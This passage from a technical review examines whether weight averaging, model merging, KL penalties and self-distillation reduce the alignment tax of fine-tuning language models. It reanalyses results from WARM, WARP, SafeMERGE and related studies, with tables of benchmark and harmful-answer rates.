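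Networks that start from different random weights tend to differ in ways like this. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model usually don't, because fine-tuning changes the weights only a little and each unit keeps roughly the same function. Such models often show linear mode connectivity, which means that any model on the straight line between two of them is at least as accurate as the weighted average of their two accuracies. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, attribute this to shared pretraining, because networks trained from scratch lack the property even when they start from the same random weights. The property has been observed in experiments, but no complete theory explains it.

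When two models have similar weights, averaging those weights produces a model whose output is close to the average of their outputs. Averaging predictions is an old way to cancel random errors, so averaging weights should help somewhat whatever the models learned.

Averaging can also keep a model near the reference while giving up relatively little of the reward gained in training. For small changes, the KL divergence from the starting model grows with the square of the distance the weights have moved, while the reward grows roughly in proportion to the distance. Keeping half of the change therefore keeps about half of the reward gain but only a quarter of the divergence. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, saw this pattern in a language model. As they mixed in more of the starting model, the divergence fell proportionally faster than the reward. Stopping training early can offer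 a similar tradeoff, but they got more reward at the same divergence by training for longer and then mixing in more of the starting model. A plausible reason is that each training step contains some random error, and the errors partly cancel over a long run.

The method comes from image classification. In 2022, Wortsman and colleagues introduced WiSE-FT, which averages a fine-tuned classifier with the pretrained model it came from, and model soups, which average several classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. Both were meant to improve accuracy on images unlike those in the fine-tuning data. Averaging was therefore known to improve image classifiers before anyone used it to reduce an alignment tax.

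### Averaging a model from before and after RLHF

Lin, Lin and colleagues ran the most direct test on language models in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023, revised 2024). They first fine-tuned the pretrained model OpenLLaMA-3B on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. This instruction-tuned model was their starting point and their baseline for measuring the alignment tax.

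They then trained it on the HH-RLHF preference data, mainly by rejection sampling. In each round the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the language model learned to imitate the winners. They ran ten rounds and tested three kinds of ability:

- common sense, with four sets of multiple-choice questions (ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, RACE and PIQA)
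- reading comprehension, with SQuAD and DROP, scored by F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer
- French-to-English translation, scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation

As the reward rose, the reading and translation scores kept falling, while common-sense accuracy rose at first and then fell. Across all the methods that Lin and colleagues plotted, translation scores range from about 5 to 30 and reading scores from about 11 to 18, but common-sense accuracy only from about 53.8% to 55.2%. The early rise in common-sense accuracy is a small negative tax measured against the starting model, and it came from free training without any averaging.

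Lin and colleagues compared averaging with several other ways to limit forgetting: stopping early, penalizing changes to the weights, restricting training to a small set of added parameters (LoRA), penalizing changes in the model's predictions, and averaging with a moving copy during training. Every method, including averaging, improved benchmark scores but lowered reward somewhat. Averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others.

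It also did well against two methods that they tested separately. One was replay, which mixes pretraining text into the alignment training. Even with four times as much replayed text as alignment data, replay beat averaging only on reading comprehension. The replayed text was still just 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion tokens used in pretraining. (The paper puts the share at about 0.03%, which leaves out the factor of four.)

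The other was a KL penalty, which they tested with PPO at strengths of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. Below 0.05, the model collapsed before it reached its best reward and ended up worse than at 0.05, so the penalty was already helping to keep training stable, as in the experiments with checkable answers. Averaging still preserved more ability for the same reward.

The reward in these comparisons comes from the researchers' own reward model, so it measures only the proxy. Reading and translation performance fell throughout training, so the starting model was better at both than any later checkpoint. Averaging recovered some of the performance lost during RLHF, so the tax is negative relative to the unconstrained baseline but not necessarily relative to the reference.

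### The feature-diversity proposition

Lin and colleagues use a simplified model of classification to explain why averaging works. Two models each rely on n features and share n_o of them. Each feature has probability p of pointing to a random class instead of the right one. A single model's accuracy is then F((1 − p)√n), where F is an increasing function.

The proposition compares two extremes. If the models' tasks have no classes in common, averaging changes neither model's accuracy. If the tasks have the same classes, the gain from averaging is

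F(√2 × (1 − p) × n / √(n + n_o)) − F((1 − p)√n)

which is zero when the models share all their features and positive otherwise. In words, averaging helps most when two models do similar tasks with different features, because different features seldom fail together. By this formula, the averaged model is as accurate as a single model with 2n²/(n + n_o) features. With 20 features each and none shared, that is 40.

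However, the derivation contains a mistake. The formula is correct for averaging two models' predictions, but not for averaging their weights. In the simplified model, one set of weights selects features and a second set turns them into a decision. Averaging predictions halves the influence of a feature that only one model uses, while averaging weights halves the feature's weights in both sets, which leaves a quarter of its influence. Under the paper's own definition of weight averaging, the effective number of features is 2(n + n_o)²/(n + 7n_o).

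| Features shared, out of 20 | Effective features, predictions averaged | Effective features, weights averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 32 | 22.7 |
| 10 | 26.7 | 20 |
| 15 | 22.9 | 19.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 |

The corrected theory predicts that averaging the models' weights gives no benefit once they share half their features, and does slight harm when they share slightly more. A trained model and its starting point probably share most of their features, so the theory predicts almost no gain in the case it was meant to explain.

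### Averaging only some of the layers

The proposition led to an informative experiment. The lower layers of a network, those nearest the input, are thought to handle basic features that nearly every task needs, such as the meanings of words. Earning reward and answering benchmark questions should therefore use these layers in similar ways. If the theory is right, averaging the lower layers should help more than averaging the upper ones.

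Lin and colleagues divided the 26 layers of OpenLLaMA-3B into three groups (1–8, 9–17 and 18–26). They averaged one group at a time with the starting model and kept the RLHF weights in the other two. Averaging layers 1–8 raised both the reward and the reading score. The same happened with PPO and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

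This is the most interesting result in the study because the model became more capable without losing reward. The benefit appeared where the theory predicted, but the experiment doesn't test the theory's explanation, since nobody measured which features the two models used or how much they overlapped. A simpler explanation is that RLHF had changed the lower layers in ways that helped neither task, and averaging undid some of the damage. One check would be to freeze the lower layers during RLHF. If that worked as well as averaging, feature diversity would not be needed to explain the gain.

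Lin and colleagues then built a method that gives each of three groups of layers its own α. It fixes the average of the three values and chooses the values that make high-reward answers most likely. Using six or nine groups worked slightly less well, probably because of overfitting. They recommend an overall α of 0.2. Their formula makes α the trained model's share, but they report no loss of reward at 0.2, which suggests that α was the starting model's share in practice.

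They applied this setting to two larger models that other developers had already aligned. Zephyr-7B-β is a version of Mistral-7B trained with DPO, and Zephyr-7B-Gemma is based on Google's Gemma-7B. The win rate is the share of AlpacaEval prompts on which a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answer over GPT-4's.

| Test | Zephyr-7B-β | Zephyr-7B-β, averaged | Zephyr-7B-Gemma | Zephyr-7B-Gemma, averaged |
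|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 8.10% | 9.32% | 11.3% | 11.5% |
| Reading | 37.47 | 38.93 | 41.15 | 42.45 |
| Common sense | 66.34 | 66.55 | 66.3 | 66.4 |
| Translation | 36.55 | 37.23 | 38.09 | 38.71 |

All eight scores went up, but the win rates are too noisy to show an improvement. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts. If each comparison counts as a win or a loss, the standard error of a win rate of 8.10% is √(0.081 × 0.919 / 805), or 0.96 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two independent win rates of about this size is 1.4 points. The first Zephyr model gained 1.22 points, or about ten prompts, and the second gained 0.2 points, or fewer than two prompts.

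Both versions of a model answered the same prompts, so the difference between them is less noisy than calculated. But their results would need a correlation of about 0.8 for the larger gain to reach two standard errors. It is safer to conclude that averaging did not noticeably hurt the win rate. The gains in reading comprehension, 1.46 and 1.30 points, are more convincing because SQuAD and DROP each have thousands of questions.

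The comparison leaves out the models that Zephyr's developers started from, so it shows a negative tax only against the unconstrained baseline. It also leaves out ordinary averaging with a single α, which would be needed to measure how much the layer-wise method added.

### Averaging models trained on different rewards

Other researchers have averaged several trained models with one another to make a "soup". This also holds the result close to the reference, because the average moves toward the starting model even though that model is not included in it. For example, if two models have moved the same distance from their common start in directions at right angles, their average is only 71% as far from the start as either of them. The average of five such models is only 45% as far.

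Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, fine-tuned copies of one model on different rewards and averaged the resulting models. For summarizing news, they began with an instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B and trained one copy to write complete summaries and another to write factual ones. By changing the proportions in the average, they could choose a balance between completeness and factuality after training. The usual alternative is to train a separate model on each weighted combination of the rewards.

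Each approach's score is the area between its set of trade-offs and an ideal point, so lower is better. Soups scored 0.367 on news summaries, against 0.340 for separate training, and 1.176 on summaries of Reddit posts, against 1.186. The approaches performed about equally well, but soups needed much less training because two runs covered every balance. The models were not compared at equal KL divergence, so these figures cannot show whether a soup earns more reward than a single model that has drifted equally far.

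Some of the image experiments gave a clearer gain. Rame and colleagues trained two image generators, each with a reward from a different model of what people find attractive. Mixing 10% or 20% of the second generator into the first raised the first one's score on its own reward. The second generator did poorly on that reward by itself, so the improvement can't have come from adding a better model. It looks like the usual benefit of averaging, which cancels some of each model's errors.

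### Averaging the judges

The constraint in WARM applies to the reward model, not the language model. Ramé and colleagues trained several reward models on the same comparisons of summaries, varying the settings and data order slightly, and used their average as the reward model in RLHF. They measured true quality with a larger reward model whose score the language model was not trained to maximize.

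With a single judge, the language model's true score rose and then collapsed as the model moved away from its starting point. With an averaged judge, the score was higher at the same KL divergence and the collapse came later. Averaging six judges gave the highest peak, while averaging ten delayed the collapse further without raising the peak. The best model trained with six averaged judges won 79.4% of direct comparisons against a model trained with the best single judge. The language model that decided these comparisons had also labeled the training data, so the win rate measures how well the trained model satisfied that labeler.

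Ramé and colleagues explain the gain with the same simplified model that Lin and colleagues used, and here the distinction between averaging weights and averaging predictions is correct. If a training run learns a given feature with probability q, averaging many models' predictions scales the feature by q, while averaging their weights scales it by q². If 90% of runs learn one feature and 20% learn another, averaging predictions makes the first 4.5 times as influential as the second, and averaging weights makes it about 20 times as influential. Features that only a few runs learn are more likely to be chance patterns in the data, so averaging weights should reduce memorization.

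Ramé and colleagues tested the idea by reversing a quarter of the training labels. The weight-averaged judge agreed with the reversed labels less often than an average of the judges' predictions did, and it was more accurate on new kinds of summaries. They describe the effect as regularization. They also point out that it is limited, because if every judge prefers long summaries, their average will too.

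The best KL penalty was weaker with the averaged judge than with a single judge. This fits the mathematics of KL penalties, since a more accurate proxy reduces the need to stay close to the reference.

### Three kinds of averaging in one method

WARP averages models in three ways. During training, the KL penalty uses a moving average of the model as its anchor. After two or more separate runs, WARP merges the resulting models. Finally, it averages the merged model with the starting point, and the result can start another round.

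The second step uses spherical interpolation, which combines the directions of the changes but preserves their length. When two changes are at right angles, the merged change is 41% longer than their plain average. In tests on Gemma 7B, spherical interpolation produced higher reward than plain averaging, at a slightly higher KL divergence.

The weight changes were almost at right angles to each other, although the runs differed only in the order of the prompts. This suggests that most of each change was particular to its run. If the useful part of the change is common to all runs and the rest is close to random, averaging regularizes the model by keeping the useful part and shrinking the rest.

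Ramé and colleagues found that merging trained models and then moving the result back toward the starting model gave more reward at a given KL divergence than any point along the original training runs. Merging up to five models improved the trade-off further. But they measured reward with the same reward model they had used in training. It was the largest available, so they had no stronger one to check the results independently, and they warned that it was accurate only near the starting model.

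Side-by-side comparisons with other companies' models are a better check. Each verdict counts as 0.5 for "slightly better", 1 for "better" or 1.5 for "much better", with negative values for losses.

| Model | Against Mistral 7B v1 | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run with moving anchor | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, round 1 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, round 3 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
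| WARP, round 5 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The first row is close to an unaveraged baseline, apart from its anchor. One round of WARP improved on it by about 0.06, equivalent to one more "slightly better" verdict in every eight comparisons. The gain stopped growing after the third round. The gain also took more computing. The first round used two runs of 9,000 steps, and the first three rounds used 46,000 steps in total.

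On standard benchmarks, the third-round model beat Google's released Gemma 7B 1.1 on all six tests. It scored 66.8 on the GSM8K maths problems, compared with 55.6 for Gemma 1.1, and 57.6 on MMLU, compared with 56.4. These scores measure ability, but they provide little evidence about the effect of averaging, because Gemma 1.1 was not the same model trained in the same way without averaging. Ramé and colleagues do not give benchmark scores for the single run.

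Averaging can also produce the reference itself. *Model Soup for Better RLHF* describes a method called SALSA, which averages two separately fine-tuned models and uses the result as the reference for the KL penalty. The paper reports that SALSA earned higher rewards than ordinary PPO on Llama-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B, and that the model moved further from its reference. Both of the averaged models had been trained only on example answers, so extra alignment training does not explain any advantage the averaged reference had over an ordinary one.

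### How aligned the starting models were

Researchers who average an RLHF model with its starting point are usually mixing in a less aligned model. The starting models in WARP and in the experiments by Lin and colleagues had learned to imitate example answers but had not yet been trained on human preferences, so averaging reverses part of the alignment training. If reading and translation improve as a result, the natural conclusion is that RLHF had overwritten some older skills and averaging restored them. It would be strange to credit that gain to alignment. Merging with a safety-trained model is different because the reference is then the more aligned of the two models.

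The best reply is to compare the same mixtures with the starting model, which tests whether adding some alignment training improves ability. It did for common sense, where the first rounds of RLHF raised accuracy before later rounds lowered it. The layer experiment also supports this reply. Averaging the lower layers raised both reward and reading scores, as it would if the two depended on some of the same features. Lin and colleagues suggest better representations of words as an example.

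The results are compatible with shared structure, but only in a weak form. Better representations of words would help a model answer any request, including a harmful one, so they connect ability with helpfulness more than with safety. The early rise in common-sense accuracy is also small, and more practice at answering questions might have caused it. Repeating the first few rounds with winners picked at random would test this. If accuracy rose just as much, the human preferences behind the reward would not have caused the rise.

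## Experiments that pull a fine-tuned model back toward a safety-aligned one

Developers often take a model that already refuses dangerous requests and fine-tune it for an ordinary job, such as answering medical questions. This tends to weaken the refusals. The starting point is the more aligned of the two models, unlike in the RLHF experiments, so pulling the fine-tuned model back toward it should restore some safety. In several experiments, this pull improved the model's skill at the new job, even though a loss would be expected because the original model never trained for it.

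### Merging a fine-tuned model with its original

In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) used LoRA to fine-tune the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B on four kinds of task. They then averaged the weights of each fine-tuned model with those of its original. They tested giving the fine-tuned model a share of 0.1 to 0.9 in the average and kept the share that did best on the task's validation data, without considering safety. They averaged every score over three random seeds.

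The reasoning and code scores measure correct answers. The medical advice and tool use scores measure similarity to a reference answer, which another language model calculated and which is shown here out of 100. The harm columns give the attack success rate on HEx-PHI, which is the percentage of its 330 harmful requests that an automatic classifier judged the model to have answered harmfully.

| Task and model | Original | Plain fine-tuning | Merged | Harm, plain | Harm, merged |
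|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, Llama | 61.30 | 67.84 | 69.23 | 12.41 | 6.38 |
| Reasoning, Gemma | 28.98 | 39.16 | 40.07 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Reasoning, Qwen | 24.16 | 65.94 | 66.96 | 17.88 | 12.32 |
| Code, Llama | 71.63 | 74.19 | 75.32 | 11.67 | 4.27 |
| Code, Gemma | 51.96 | 52.63 | 53.04 | 5.76 | 3.03 |
| Code, Qwen | 85.89 | 88.06 | 89.37 | 7.98 | 7.88 |
| Medical, Llama | 52.42 | 57.11 | 57.38 | 38.85 | 4.06 |
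| Medical, Gemma | 51.51 | 52.54 | 52.43 | 1.92 | 1.21 |
| Medical, Qwen | 52.71 | 57.51 | 57.21 | 12.42 | 11.11 |
| Tool use, Llama | 89.79 | 89.89 | 92.66 | 3.45 | 2.44 |
| Tool use, Gemma | 72.80 | 88.02 | 87.93 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Tool use, Qwen | 93.57 | 93.69 | 94.89 | 8.08 | 9.39 |

Merging beat plain fine-tuning on the task in 9 of the 12 comparisons, and it beat the original model in all 12. The tax is negative against both baselines, which is rare among the cases so far. Beating the original is easier, though, because it had no training on these tasks.

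If merging made no difference, nine or more wins out of 12 would happen about 7% of the time. Separating the results by type of score gives stronger evidence. Merging won all six comparisons that measured correct answers, by 1.03 points on average, but only three of the six that measured similarity. The reasoning gains are the most convincing because that test has about 6,500 questions. The code test has only 164 problems, so a one-point gain is fewer than two problems.

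### What the regularization controls matched

Farn and colleagues also tried two standard kinds of regularization. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training, and weight decay shrinks the trained parameters slightly at each step. The next table shows their results averaged over tasks and models. AdvBench is a second set of 520 harmful requests.

| Training | Wins over plain fine-tuning | Average gain, correct answers | Average gain, similarity | Harm, AdvBench | Harm, HEx-PHI |
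|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | – | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| Plain fine-tuning | – | – | – | 3.9% | 10.1% |
| Weight decay | 8 of 12 | +0.02 | +0.64 | 4.4% | 11.7% |
| Dropout | 8 of 12 | +0.14 | +0.62 | 4.7% | 12.2% |
| Merging | 9 of 12 | +1.03 | +0.62 | 0.7% | 5.2% |

Both controls matched merging on similarity, and dropout beat merging on tool use for all three models. But neither control increased correct answers as much as merging did, or restored any safety on average.

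However, weight decay was too weak to be a fair control. With a learning rate of at most 0.0001, a decay coefficient of at most 0.5 and 500 training steps, the parameters shrink by no more than 500 × 0.0001 × 0.5, or 2.5%. A LoRA update is the product of two matrices, so it shrinks by at most about 5%. Merging in equal shares shrinks the update by 50%.

The weight-decay runs were thus nearly the same as plain fine-tuning, so their scores roughly show how much results vary by chance. These scores differed from those of plain fine-tuning by up to 0.72 points on correct answers and 3.40 on similarity. Five of merging's six gains in correct answers are larger than 0.72, but none of its similarity gains reaches 3.40. This standard is slightly too strict for merging, because each merged model came from the same run as the plain model it was compared with.

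A stronger form of ordinary regularization could still explain the gain. A fine-tuned model's weights are the original weights plus an update. Averaging them with the original, with a share of λ for the fine-tuned model, gives

original + λ × update

Merging therefore only scales down the update. It can be applied to any starting model, safe or unsafe, and it had improved image classifiers years earlier.

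The plain runs may also have done worse than they could have because they ended at a high learning rate. Farn and colleagues planned three passes through the data but found that models did better earlier, so for most tasks they used the model from step 500 of about 3,400. They lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve. If that curve covered all three passes, the rate at step 500 was still about 95% of its peak. Training at a high rate leaves random error in the weights, which gradually lowering the rate normally removes. Scaling down the update also removes some of it. A plain run that ended with a low learning rate would show how much of the one-point gain remains.

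### Recovering instruction following

Fine-tuning also damaged the more general skill of following instructions. IFEval tests whether a model obeys precise instructions about the form of its answer. Llama-3-8B lost accuracy on it after fine-tuning on each of the tasks, with the largest losses after the reasoning and medical data. Merging brought accuracy back close to the original model's level. This is a negative tax relative to the plain fine-tuned model, but merging only recovered accuracy the original already had. The recovery also doesn't imply a link between obeying instructions and refusing harmful requests. If fine-tuning overwrote both, a smaller update would restore both.

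### Merging only the layers that lost safety

Scaling down the whole update also weakens changes that did no harm to safety. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, tried to leave those changes alone. Their method has three steps:

1. For each layer, subtract the pretrained model's weights from the aligned model's. The difference stands for what alignment training did to that layer.
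2. Project the fine-tuning update onto the space that this difference defines, and measure the cosine similarity between the update and its projection. A low value means that fine-tuning moved the layer in a direction unrelated to alignment training.
3. Where the similarity is below a threshold, replace the update with a weighted mean of itself and the matching update from a "safe model".

Djuhera and colleagues made the safe model by further training the original on up to 2,500 examples of safe answers to harmful prompts. The reference therefore had more safety training than the model the developer started with. The difference in the first step includes everything that post-training changed, including helpfulness and answer format, so it measures safety only loosely.

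The experiments used four models, fine-tuned on GSM8K maths problems and on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. The harm columns give the percentage of harmful answers on the DirectHarm test.

| Model and task | Plain fine-tuning | SafeMERGE | SafeLoRA | Whole-model merging | Harm, plain | Harm, SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, maths | 27.37 | 26.96 | 26.15 | 25.90 | 27.8 | 7.5 |
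| Llama-2-7B, biomedical | 72.60 | 72.20 | 71.40 | 64.50 | 12.5 | 8.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 78.24 | 78.50 | 77.90 | 77.10 | 28.3 | 8.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, biomedical | 78.80 | 79.00 | 78.30 | 77.40 | 23.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen-2-7B, maths | 70.13 | 72.90 | 74.37 | 69.30 | 25.3 | 8.2 |
| Qwen-2-7B, biomedical | 79.60 | 80.30 | 82.80 | 78.50 | 26.0 | 8.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, maths | 77.00 | 78.40 | 78.10 | 65.70 | 22.1 | 10.1 |
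| Qwen-2.5-7B, biomedical | 78.80 | 79.50 | 79.10 | 77.60 | 20.2 | 11.1 |

SafeMERGE beat plain fine-tuning on the task in six of eight cases, by 0.65 points on average. The two wins with Llama-3.1 were only 0.2 and 0.26 points. Most of the average comes from the Qwen models, where SafeLoRA and SafeInstruct also beat plain fine-tuning in all four comparisons. SafeLoRA replaces suspect updates with their projections, while SafeInstruct adds safety examples to the training data. Since three such different methods all improved on the baseline, it may have been overtrained, especially as the maths runs made six passes through the data.

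The advantage also disappeared when Djuhera and colleagues tested the same four models on three sets of questions about telecommunications. SafeMERGE beat plain fine-tuning in three of 12 cases, tied in one and lost in eight, scoring 0.19 points lower on average. For the maths and biomedical tasks, they had used the test scores to choose the threshold and mixing weight. For telecommunications, they reused the thresholds and fixed the mixing weight at 0.7. Tuning on the test set may therefore explain part of the earlier gain, although they repeated the search for one model on a separate fifth of the data and found about the same threshold. Harmful answers fell sharply in all 12 telecommunications cases, so the evidence for the safety benefit is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in ability.

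The study also includes the closest thing to an independent repeat of whole-model merging. The merged models scored below plain fine-tuning on all eight main tasks and all 12 telecommunications tasks, and by more than 11 points with Qwen-2.5 on maths. Djuhera and colleagues gave the original model a fixed weight of 0.5, whereas Farn and colleagues chose the weight that gave the best task score, which made them much more likely to find a gain. The formula printed for the repeat also adds 0.5 times the original model's parameters to the fine-tuned model's without scaling the latter down, so the merge was not an average if the code followed that formula.

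As Djuhera and colleagues raised the threshold, so that more layers took in the safe model's updates, harmful answers became rarer but task scores fell. Giving the safe model more weight had the same effect. If shared structure had made the model more capable, task scores should have risen with the safe model's contribution, at least at first.

Pulling a fine-tuned model toward a safe reference can leave it worse at maths than the original model, depending on which layers are selected. When Djuhera and colleagues selected layers by how far they had moved instead of by direction, Llama-3.1's maths score fell to 42.1, compared with 78.24 for the fine-tuned model and 73.80 for the original.

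### Penalties during supervised fine-tuning

A developer can also apply the pull during training, by adding a KL penalty toward the aligned original. For supervised fine-tuning the result is simple if the penalty uses the forward KL, in which the reference model comes first. For a given prompt, write d(y) for the share of training examples that give answer y and q(y) for the original model's probability of that answer. Up to a constant, training minimizes the cross-entropy (the average of −log p(y)) over the examples plus β times the cross-entropy over the original's answers. The sum is 1 + β times the cross-entropy over a weighted mixture of the two. The best model matches that mixture:

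p(y) = (d(y) + β × q(y)) / (1 + β)

Suppose the fine-tuning examples always give the right answer and the original model gives it 10% of the time. Training without a penalty can reach 100% accuracy, but the optimum is 82% at β = 0.25 and 55% at β = 1. Such a penalty prevents some of the learning at any strength. It raises accuracy only where the original model is right more often than the examples are.

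Applying the penalty to other prompts, such as harmful requests or general conversation, avoids this direct conflict. It can still impair learning, as Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues found, because the network uses the same parameters for all prompts.

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes a similar drawback. The company wanted an assistant that could answer questions about its internal documents, so it fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on them. To preserve the model's existing skills, it added conversations that Qwen3-8B had generated to the training data, which works like a forward KL penalty on conversation prompts.

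| Training | Knowledge of company documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 18% | 85% |
| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% conversations | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then distillation from the original | 41% | 83% |

Mixing in conversations preserved most of the model's ability to follow instructions but lowered its knowledge score by seven points. Some of that drop may come from having fewer documents in the mixture. No mixture kept the original IFEval score. With LoRA, another common way to limit the change, the model learned less from the documents and still lost some of its ability to follow instructions.

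Thinking Machines Lab also compared sources for the conversations. Answers written by Qwen3-8B, the model being trained, protected its skills better than answers written by the larger Qwen3-32B. This suggests that closeness to the model being trained mattered more than answer quality, though the two models also differ in their post-training.

### An earlier checkpoint as the teacher

The last row of the table comes from on-policy distillation. The fine-tuned model (the student) writes answers to general conversation prompts. The original model (the teacher) assigns a probability to each token in those answers, and training penalizes tokens to which the student assigns a higher probability than the teacher does. This is the KL penalty of RLHF with no other reward. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), several large developers, including those of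 Qwen3 and GLM-5, use on-policy distillation in post-training. Their teacher is not necessarily an older copy of the student.

Distillation raised IFEval from 79% to 83%, as intended. It also raised knowledge of the documents from 36% to 41%, although it used no documents and the teacher scored only 18% on them. The student can't have learned the facts from this teacher.

Most likely, the student already had the knowledge and became better at using it in answers. A model that follows instructions poorly will get a question wrong even if it was trained on the relevant document. If following instructions counts as part of alignment, as it does under the helpful, honest and harmless definition, restoring an aligned behavior raised a measured ability. That behavior was a form of helpfulness, and Thinking Machines Lab did not test refusals.

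The sign of the tax depends on the baseline here too. It is −5 points compared with the same mixture before distillation, and +2 compared with training on documents alone, which reached 43%. The distilled model also had an extra stage of training, and none of the figures includes a measure of chance variation.

Distillation from an older copy may not always restore so much. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation* found that the method works when the student and teacher have compatible ways of reasoning and the teacher has something new to offer. An older copy meets both conditions after heavy forgetting, since it resembles the student and still has the lost skills. It has little to offer a student that has kept most of its skills.

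### A teacher that has seen an example answer

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on a new task using a teacher that stays close to the student. The teacher is the model itself with a worked example of the current problem in its prompt. The student is given only the problem, writes an answer, and learns to match the teacher's probabilities at each token. In most of the experiments, the teacher's weights were a moving average of the student's.

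On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of problems without the example and 100% with it. The example changed the model's answers but had little effect on how it wrote. The model with the example, which served as the teacher, also stayed closer to the original model than a plain fine-tuned model did, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26.

Self-distillation beat plain fine-tuning in most of the tests:

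| Test | Original | Plain fine-tuning | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New facts, direct questions | 0% | 80% | 89% |
| New facts, indirect questions | 0% | 80% | 98% |
| Medical questions, Olmo-3-7B-Think | 31.2% | 23.5% | 43.7% |

The medical result is a clear case of the constrained model beating both the unconstrained baseline and its starting point. But the training examples were worse than the model's own way of working. Olmo-3-7B-Think reasons at length before it answers, and the examples contained only answers. Plain fine-tuning taught it to reason less, and its average response fell from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. Self-distillation kept the average at 4,180. Plain fine-tuning on examples with full reasoning would have been a stronger baseline.

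Self-distillation also preserved the model's older skills better than plain fine-tuning did. Distilling from the original model after plain fine-tuning, as Thinking Machines Lab did, only partly restored the lost skills.

On science questions, the method beat plain fine-tuning by seven points with a 14-billion-parameter model and by four with a 7-billion one, but it did worse with a 3-billion model because that model made poor use of the examples. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues also had difficulty using the method to turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons step by step. That change requires a large shift in how the model writes, which training with this teacher discourages. Training also took about four times as long as plain fine-tuning.

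One comparison kept the teacher fixed and varied the training data. A student that imitated the teacher's answers did better than one given plain fine-tuning, but worse than one trained on its own answers. Because the teacher was the same, its alignment cannot explain the difference between training on the teacher's answers and training on the student's own.

The tests of older skills also did not include harmful requests. The closest evidence on safety comes from a 2024 method by Yang and colleagues, also called self-distillation, in which the model generates its own training data. Farn and colleagues cite it as having reduced harmful tendencies.

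### Distance from the original model and forgetting

All of these methods keep a model near its original. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proposed a simple theory that would explain why this preserves ability: the KL divergence from the original, measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets. The R² of 0.96 that Lambert cites comes from their smallest experiment, in which they trained a network to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how well it still recognized pictures of clothes. For language models, R² was 0.71.

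In the digit experiment, any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number, so many models could solve the task perfectly. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal calculated which set of correct labels required the smallest KL divergence from the original network, then used supervised learning to train a network on those labels. It forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning. They argued that reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning because it tends to find the solutions closest to the original model. Their runs had no KL penalty, so this tendency came from training on the model's own answers.

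Staying close to the original model protected a digit classifier's older skill even though the classifier had no safety training, so this kind of benefit doesn't require alignment. In the same experiment, measures of weight change predicted forgetting poorly, with an R² between 0.34 and 0.58. This raises a question about merging, which limits how far the weights move.

The theory is less reliable for larger models. *Retaining by Doing* reports a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting (an R² of 0.27). In some pairs, the model with the lower divergence forgot more. For example, Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks at a divergence of 39.3 when it learned general-knowledge questions from its own answers, but 28.9 points at a divergence of 48.4 when it learned from a larger model's answers.

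That study is more relevant here because its measure of forgetting includes two sets of safety tests. With reinforcement learning, Llama-3.1-8B gained 14.6 points on general knowledge and 0.2 points on the other tasks. With supervised fine-tuning on answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a stronger model that is also aligned, it gained 11.1 points on general knowledge and lost 38.5 on the other tasks. The study found that the KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. The published averages combine safety with maths and other skills, so they do not show whether safety rose and fell with those skills.

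### An equally capable reference without safety training

In none of these experiments did the researchers replace the aligned original with an equally capable model that had no safety training.

The merging results allow a rough test of whether the reference's safety produced the gain, because the three original models were not equally safe. On HEx-PHI, the original Qwen model gave harmful answers to 9.1% of requests, Llama to 1.2% and Gemma to none. If safety were the cause, Gemma should have gained most, but its average gain in correct answers was only 0.66 points, compared with 1.17 for Qwen and 1.26 for Llama. The models also differ in size and in many other ways, so this is only weak evidence against that explanation.

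How much safety merging restored also poorly predicted how much skill improved. After medical training, merging cut Llama's harmful answers by 35 points and raised its task score by 0.27. Qwen's code score rose by 1.31 points, while its harmful answers barely changed.

For SafeMERGE, a useful control would replace the safe model with one trained on the same number of ordinary questions and answers. Another would scale down the selected updates without adding the safe model's updates. If either control gave the same task scores, the safety examples would not have caused the gain.

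The matched-reference experiment is easiest with distillation, because the teacher can be any model whose token probabilities are available. In the company-assistant experiment, the teacher could be a version of Qwen3-8B with the same post-training except for refusal training. It would need the same IFEval score as the original so that it could restore instruction following equally well. If knowledge of the documents still rose from 36% to 41%, refusal training would not have contributed to the increase.

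## Before-and-after comparisons of aligned models

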